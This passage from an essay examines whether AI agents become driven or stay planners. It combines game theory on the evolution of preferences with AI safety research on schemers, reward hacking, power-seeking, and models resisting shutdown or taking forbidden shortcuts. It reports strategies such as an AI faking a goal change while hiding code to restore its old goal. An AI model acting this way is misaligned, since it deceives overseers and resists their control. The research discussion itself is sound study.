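Under this theorem, some amount of almost any kind of distortion will help, but the amount may be negative, so the useful trait need not be ambition. A firm that slightly disliked selling would lose money in this market, but in other games a little modesty or kindness might help. The theorem covers only games in which players can vary their actions by small degrees, so it doesn't apply to the button game, which has three options.

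Dai's race for the second galaxy is one of the rare exceptions. B spends the most when A spends a quarter of a galaxy, so a small change from that amount has almost no effect on B's spending. No visible drive, however strong, would leave A with more than 0.75 of a galaxy, although a reckless one can increase A's share.

Heifetz and colleagues then let selection act on the players. Types with higher real payoffs become more common because they have more descendants or others imitate them. The same mathematics describes successful types that gain influence by taking part in a larger share of interactions rather than by multiplying. As long as players can see each other's preferences, the population almost never settles on players who care only about their real payoffs.

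The result is different if preferences are completely hidden. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya consider a population whose members have all sorts of preferences and meet at random. When evolution selects them by the real success of their actions, the overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the real game. In the market, firms go back to producing 4 units each. Some might still have unusual preferences, but only ones that don't change how the population behaves. Several others, including the economists Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, also found that players who pursue their real payoffs are evolutionarily stable when preferences are hidden.

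Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose driven firms are still rare, and a rival that can't see the drive assumes it is facing an ordinary firm. A drive worth $3 a unit raises a firm's profit only if rivals see it more than about 53% of the time. For a drive worth 30 cents, the threshold is about 6%. So a small drive can survive even if rivals rarely see it, but it won't produce a large advantage.

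Heifetz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a family of games that resembles this market. Each player's real payoff is

(α − bxⱼ − xᵢ)xᵢ,

where xᵢ is its own level of activity, xⱼ is the other player's, α sets the size of the opportunity, and b is how much one player's activity hurts the other. Each player sees the other's drive with some random error. If the range of possible drives at the start is wide but limited, the population settles on a drive of

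b²α / (4 + 2b − b²).

This is above zero unless b is zero, in which case the players don't affect each other. In the limiting case of b = 1, the products are identical, and with α = 12 the formula gives a drive worth $2.40 a unit. Each firm then produces 4.8 units and earns $11.52, compared with $16 if neither had a drive.

If b is negative, each player's work makes the other's more productive, and the drive is still positive. With b = −0.5 and α = 12, the partners push each other to work harder, and each earns about 66.6 instead of 64. A drive that wastes money when the players are rivals can therefore help both when they work together. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) develop a general method for finding where preferences settle, and apply it to overconfidence and to preferences about how others fare.

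### A planner can change what it wants

These results seem to show that a pure planner can lose to a driven one even if it makes no mistakes, but the planner could foresee this and acquire the drive itself. Someone who knows that enjoying sales would raise profits has a reason to start enjoying them, if possible, or to hire a manager who already does. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem covers such delegation. In almost every game of the type they study, a player gains by sending a representative whose preferences differ from its own, provided the other side knows what the representative wants.

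AI systems might be able to change their goals directly. In his early work on AI drives, Omohundro suggested that an AI might give itself a taste for costly revenge to deter attackers. Miller and colleagues develop this idea by imagining a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence whose worried programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. If they would otherwise have switched it off nine times out of ten, it would do better to make half as many paperclips for certain.

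Miller and colleagues argue that actually changing its goal may help an AI get more paperclips, because other agents may respond to the goal itself and not just to what the AI does. If they responded only to its behavior, the AI could apparently keep its old goal and act as though it cared about the programmers whenever that would lead to more paperclips. In Miller and colleagues' extreme example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you unless you actually change your values, so pretending won't help.

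They think an AI will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to advance its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its goal. An AI much more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to change, because other agents' reactions wouldn't matter to it.

The first condition also shows why self-modification wouldn't help A in the button game. If A made itself as hostile as B, it would press the button and win 60% of the time. By A's present values, that is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A would refuse the change. A loses the contest for influence because it also cares about something else. The firm in the market can benefit from modifying itself, since $18 is better than $16 even by its original standard.

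Copying a drive late can still help. Suppose one firm already values each unit sold at an extra $3, and its rival is earning $9. If the rival visibly gives itself a drive worth $2.25 a unit, it will earn about $10.10 and the first firm about $11.80, which raises the rival's share of the profits from 33% to 46%. With the full $3 drive, the rival would have half the profits but earn slightly less. Strategy-stealing works here in that it makes the shares nearly equal, but the two firms now earn about $22 together, down from $32 when neither had a drive.

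Miller and colleagues give a similar example for bargaining, in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 can expect an ordinary opponent to accept $20, but two such agents will fail to agree and get nothing. If ordinary agents split the money equally with each other and agents meet at random, the demanding type will spread until it makes up 60% of the population. Both types then average $32, compared with the $50 that everyone received before the first agent changed its values.

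The planner also has to convince others that the change is real. It could show them its code, or a group of AI systems could submit to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else. Miller and colleagues note that an agent also reveals much of what it wants through its choices, unless it acts at random. But the best outcome for the planner is usually to fool everyone while keeping its old goal. It might really change its goal but hide code that later changes it back. Other agents will suspect this and trust it less. The modified AI may not remember whether it hid such code, and because it no longer wants its old goal back, it has to use resources to search for the code.

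The ability to change its own values can make an agent harder to trust. Reputation normally discourages cheating, but an AI that has broken a promise could rewrite itself to be honest and start again. Once everyone knows that an AI could make itself visibly honest, refusing to do so looks suspicious, so an agent that would prefer to keep its values may come under pressure to change them.

### Whether the planner has copied the strategy or become driven

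The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that it can be rational to adopt a different aim when doing so would advance the original one, and he denies that this is bad faith. On his view, a profit-maximising firm that makes itself enjoy selling has made an ordinary choice of means, even though the means is a new end.

That describes the firm when it decides, but the useless-steel test gives a different result afterwards. Suppose the rival goes out of business, leaving no one to impress. A firm that wanted only profit would now produce 6 units and earn $36, but this firm still values each sale at an extra $3, so it will produce 7.5 units and earn $33.75. It has become a driven agent, and it now has a reason to resist having the drive removed.

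The planner therefore copied the strategy by giving itself the drive. A defender of the strategy-stealing argument can fairly say that planning won, since a planner chose the drive and got what it wanted from it. A critic can just as fairly reply that the agent was no longer a pure planner by the time of the contest. Whether an agent's original goals put it at a disadvantage depends on how much it can still do for those goals after the change.

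The firm that enjoys selling has given up some profit in quiet markets, but it can still spend the $18 on anything it likes, so its influence remains flexible in Christiano's sense. By contrast, the paperclip maximiser that promised half its concern to its programmers has already committed half of its influence. If an agent gives away a third of its future resources in such a deal, the deal must increase those resources by more than half for the agent to gain by its original standard.

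An agent can also end up opposing its original goal through a series of deals that it judged worthwhile at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that allies with a thumbtack maximiser, with each adopting both goals equally. A more powerful AI then threatens them with war unless they change their values to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI now hates the paperclips it was built to make.

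The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by refusing any later change that would be bad for paperclips. But the thumbtack maximiser might then have trusted it less, because part of it would still have served the old goal. In general, a partner or an opponent has reason to worry about the features that keep a planner loyal to its original aim.

Sufficiently intense competition makes this worse. Miller and colleagues describe a world where many AI systems with the same technology compete for what they need to survive, a small disadvantage is fatal, and they fail to agree on limits. If a system gets more resources by devoting more of its goal to winning over others, every system will have to devote nearly all of its goal to this. A former paperclip maximiser might survive with only a trace of its interest in paperclips. It might still produce a great many if it controlled enough of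 the universe, but most of its influence would no longer serve its original goal.

In milder competition, a planner can limit the damage by making the drive temporary. The firm's owner, who need not love selling, could hire a sales manager who does, on a contract that ends when the rival closes. The rival would still have to cut its output, as long as it could see that the owner could not dismiss the manager before then. The owner would earn $18 during the contest and $36 after it.

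## What trained AI systems show about drives and planning

The firm's owner could hire a sales manager knowing that he loved selling. A company that trains an AI system has a harder time knowing the system's motives, because training rewards behaviour, and very different motives can produce the same behaviour. The company might try to build a paperclip maker and end up with something closer to the grower or the hoarder without noticing.

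How common a type of agent is in training is a separate question from whether it would win a contest. Hoarders could be common because the developer's tasks rewarded hoarding, even if a planner would beat them in an open competition for steel.

### Motives that training can't tell apart

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the "behavioral selection model" in December 2025 as a way of predicting an AI's motives. One of them restates it in a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model treats an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", roughly the pieces of thinking that drive its actions. An action during training can lead training to strengthen the pattern behind it, and that pattern then keeps influencing what the AI does after its release. To predict the AI's motives, we should therefore ask which patterns produce the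 actions that would do the most to get those patterns selected.

Several kinds of motive do well by this standard:

| Kind of AI | What it wants | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after release, for its own sake | A high score is what it wants or leads straight to it |
| Schemer | Almost any long-term goal | A high score gets it released, with power it can use later |
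| Kludge | A mixture of things that went with high scores | Pursuing these things happens to score well |

The schemer reasons like the paperclip maker. A fitness-seeker that wants influence for its own sake is a kind of grower. A kludge could be like the hoarder if its mixture consists of urges, but it could also plan carefully how to get each thing it wants.

Suppose an AI earns points when its computer programs pass a set of tests, and it discovers that it can pass by copying the expected answers into the program. This is called reward hacking. All three kinds of AI would do it, but they would behave differently after release. A capable AI that wanted reward might find new ways to get it, and a schemer might try to take power from the people in charge. A kludge might still write programs that cheat on tests, but it would be unlikely to invent a strategy unlike anything it had done in training.

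So the model explains why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of an AI's motives, but it doesn't predict which motive to expect. The post compares AIs with people, whose curiosity, appetite for risk and desire for children all helped some of their ancestors. People have these traits to different degrees, which leads them to live very different lives in modern surroundings.

The post's author also thinks the model leaves out the AI's own reflection, which may be the main influence on its motives. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors, and something similar could happen to AIs once they can remember more, communicate with each other and control their own learning. At present they tend to fail during very long tasks because their errors accumulate. But if the author is right, an AI that is a kludge at the end of training may not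 remain one.

### Wanting power because it has been useful

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that AIs might come to seek power for its own sake, which would be a case of intrinsification. Developers want AIs that finish tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, computing time or access to other systems. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that rewarding success at these tasks will lead an AI to seek power for itself and not just for its user. In a mild form, the AI might reserve a little more computing time than it needs "just in case", and no single decision would look suspicious.

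One commenter didn't see how this differed from ordinary instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that an AI facing unpredictable requests from billions of people ought to keep something in reserve, much as people buy insurance, even if it can't say what the reserve is for. The commenter also pointed out that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level. For example, a muscle contracts on a signal without planning, but the movement still serves the person's plan. Turner replied that he meant something different, because he thought the agent as a whole would want power whether or not any larger plan called for it.

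The two views lead to different predictions when the reserve can't be useful again. An AI with no tasks left has no reason to keep buying computing time. Another commenter suggested a view in between, in which the AI takes too much power because taking power has worked so often before. Such an AI might continue for a while out of habit and then stop.

Developers could also mistakenly train an AI to value means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may eat them for another reason, such as her health. Common methods of learning goals from people's choices don't distinguish between these possibilities. An assistant that watched people earn money might likewise conclude that they wanted money for its own sake, and keep pursuing it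 for them after it had stopped doing them any good. The paper uses a simple example to show that this kind of mistake can lead to very bad outcomes in some environments.

Language models also start with many values, because they learn from text by people who wanted very different things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no single utility function could capture all these values, and that a model's replies depend partly on chance and partly on the conversation so far. This makes the kludge a natural starting point. But developers then train the model further on tasks with a clear measure of success, which could make a few of its values much stronger than the rest.

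### Thorstad's doubts

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect AIs to seek power on a catastrophic scale. Even if power is useful for many goals, agents may not pursue it, and those that do may stop short of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The paperclip maker lacks such competing values only because we imagined it with a single goal.

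Thorstad also examines a theorem that Turner and his colleagues proved in 2021, before Turner made the argument about power for its own sake. The theorem measures the power an agent has in a situation s by how well it could do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might turn out to care about:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, with later steps discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the formula subtracts it because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

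Turner and his colleagues show that situations with more options usually give an agent more power in this sense, and that keeping options open is usually the best choice. Suppose a patient agent can either let someone switch it off or enter a room where it can do one of three things for ever. If we know nothing about what it values, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will avoid being switched off three times out of four.

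Thorstad replies by replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a place the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offers nine of these activities, it contains nine of the twelve possible outcomes, and by the same reasoning the agent will choose it three times out of four. If we accept this, developers can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we think instead that a clever agent would regard all nine activities as much the same, then we can't predict much about what it will do by counting outcomes. Thorstad leans towards the second view.

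He adds that training doesn't produce values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but this doesn't make it likely that someone with an ordinary upbringing will want to harm her.

This is a good objection to any argument that treats an AI's goals as a random draw. It has less force against Turner's later argument, which starts with what training rewards and gives a reason to expect one particular value. But that argument doesn't show how strong the desire for power would be, so Thorstad can still doubt that it would be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Tarsney remarks that Thorstad's earlier paper on the theorems, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds a lack of support for the claim that AIs will seek power but doesn't show that they won't. If Thorstad is right, the contest between the paperclip maker and the grower is less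 likely to happen, but its outcome would be the same.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

Thorstad accepts that simple AIs can come to value a means as an end. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a language model is much less likely to do this, because it understands what keys are for. When he suggested hoarding keys to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it replied that this would be counterproductive.

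*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model, in mazes it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. A model's behaviour in a maze may not match what it says in a conversation.

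In another maze, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with about 76% in an identical maze without a key.

This is close to the useless-steel test, and the model partly failed it. But it still reached the goal in 99% of runs when the door was missing, unlike the agent that ignored the chests. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually lead to progress in games. If so, the key set off something like a weak urge, and we have no reason to think that the model valued keys, let alone power. The result also comes from a single small model.

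Some apparent urges may be plans based on false beliefs. Arghal and colleagues trained a second neural network to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct its internal map of the walls, the goal and its own position. In ordinary mazes without keys, an average of 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real maze were right for the reconstructed one. The researchers could also read some of the model's plans. From its activity before it began to reason, they predicted its next five moves exactly in about 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. These findings are only correlations, though, and altering the internal activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers altered every layer of the model at once.

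### When a shortcut stops being useful

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closer to testing whether AIs want resources and survival for themselves. They gave ten language models seven realistic computer tasks, including saving the results of a training run before the machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which might involve acquiring resources or keeping a system running. The researchers changed one condition at a time and recorded how often the models took the shortcut:

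| Condition | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, but useful | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden, and the only way to finish | 37 of 210 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |

The last two rows matter most here because the models had permission in both and only the usefulness of the shortcut changed. When it was no longer useful, they almost entirely stopped taking it. Telling them that the task was critically important did not change how often they broke the rules. They had usually tried the official procedure before taking a shortcut.

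A grower would have kept taking shortcuts that didn't help with the task whenever they brought in resources. Many schemers would have done the same, because the researchers made the shortcut useless only for that task, and extra resources might still have served a long-term goal. The results fit an AI that mostly aims to finish its current task and tries another method when the official one fails.

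The models could still have had motives that didn't show up. If they took useless shortcuts in one run out of every hundred, 210 independent runs would turn up at most one case about 38% of the time. A scheming model that suspected a test might also have left the resources alone. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they couldn't count suspicions that a model didn't express. They say that the experiment records behaviour and not underlying goals.

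Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of all the shortcuts in the study, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. This difference suggests that a model's motives depend heavily on the details of its training, which would be surprising if power-seeking followed from intelligence alone.

### When the game is about to end

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave language models trade-offs involving restrictions on their abilities, shutdown or deletion, and in some cases told them that they were playing the final round. This left no future in which to use those abilities, so a model that disliked restrictions only because they would hurt its later performance should stop minding them.

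Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the trade-offs much as before, which the paper takes as evidence of stable values and not strategy. The Claude models changed their choices in the opposite direction to that expected from instrumental reasoning. Only GPT-5's results partly supported the instrumental explanation, because its response to restrictions was no longer statistically significant in the final round, although its responses to deletion and shutdown still were.

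The evidence from GPT-5 is weaker than it sounds. The measured effect of a restriction shrank by only a fifth, from −0.20 to −0.16, and an effect can lose statistical significance without really changing. The results for deletion are also hard to interpret. The announcement made survival useless within the game but not outside it, so a model that wanted to go on existing for the sake of some later goal would object to deletion as much in the final round as in the first.

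What a model says it wants for itself can also change without any change in its abilities. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models further on statements describing what they were. Some of them then rejected changes to themselves, and approved of making copies of themselves, more often than before. The training gave them no new capabilities, so better planning can't explain these answers. But the questions were hypothetical, and the models answered each in a single reply, so the study shows only what they said they would choose.

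Models have resisted shutdown in other experiments, but *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that none of the results it discusses demonstrates a survival drive like an animal's. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues mention a follow-up analysis suggesting that ambiguous instructions explained much of the resistance in one such study. Researchers at Palisade, one of the groups behind these experiments, thought that training on mathematics and coding problems might be partly responsible. Their explanation fits Turner's general point, since such training rewards a model for finishing the problem and may teach it to get past obstacles.

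### Longer tasks without longer plans

AI systems can now carry out much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, which might seem to show that they are becoming planners. The most widely used measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then estimates the length of task, measured by how long the experts take, that an AI would complete half the time. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put this figure at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In May 2026, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but its current tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours. Earlier that year, METR (2026) calculated that the figure had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold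 a year.

These figures do not measure whether plans or drives produce the behaviour. METR checks whether the AI finished the task, and the hours are how long a human would need, not how far ahead the AI looks. For example, an AI that looks only one step ahead and fails if it gets any step wrong has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task if it gets 99% of steps right. If it improves to 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task, so its time horizon grows tenfold even though it still looks only one step ahead.

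Real systems plan to some extent, but METR's researchers attribute the longer time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. An AI could recover from mistakes by forecasting what would go wrong next or by following a trained habit of checking its work, so we can't infer how deeply a model plans from its time horizon. In the bird simulation, the researchers set the planning depth themselves.

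### Keeping the opportunity but removing the use

Researchers could separate plans from drives in a trained AI with the useless-steel test, which removes every use for power but leaves the AI free to gain it. They could train an AI to run a simulated factory where buying steel helps with every order, then test it on the factory's last day, when no orders remain. The AI could still buy steel as easily as before, but it couldn't sell the steel or pass it on, and the steel would disappear at closing time.

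The steel has to be useless for any goal the AI might have, because otherwise a schemer would keep buying it and look like a grower. The AI also has to understand this. To check, the researchers could ask the AI what would happen to the steel overnight, or try to read its beliefs from its internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues did with the mazes.

If the AI kept buying, the researchers could tell a grower from a hoarder by, for example, offering it a bar of steel that would make it lose two bars an hour later. They should also sell something equally noticeable that had never been useful in training, such as paint. An AI that bought as much paint as steel might be responding to whatever was in front of it, which would be a different problem from wanting resources.

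The researchers could also measure the strength of the drive by deducting points for each useless bar and raising the penalty until the AI stopped buying them. A drive hardly affects an AI that would give up only a thousandth of its score for it, but an AI that would give up half might ruin the factory.

Researchers could test Turner's explanation by training a second group of AIs for which steel helped with only half of the orders. If repeated reward turns a means into an end, the first group should buy more steel than the second when it is useless. Bouton's rats likewise formed a habit only when food was available with every tone.

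All this would show what training had produced, but not whether the drive helps an AI compete. To test that, the researchers could run a further experiment in which equally skilled AIs, some with the drive and some without it, compete for a limited supply of steel after steel has become useful again. They would need to run it both with the AIs' motives visible to their rivals and with them hidden, because whether the firm that loved selling gained from its drive depended on whether its rivals knew about it.
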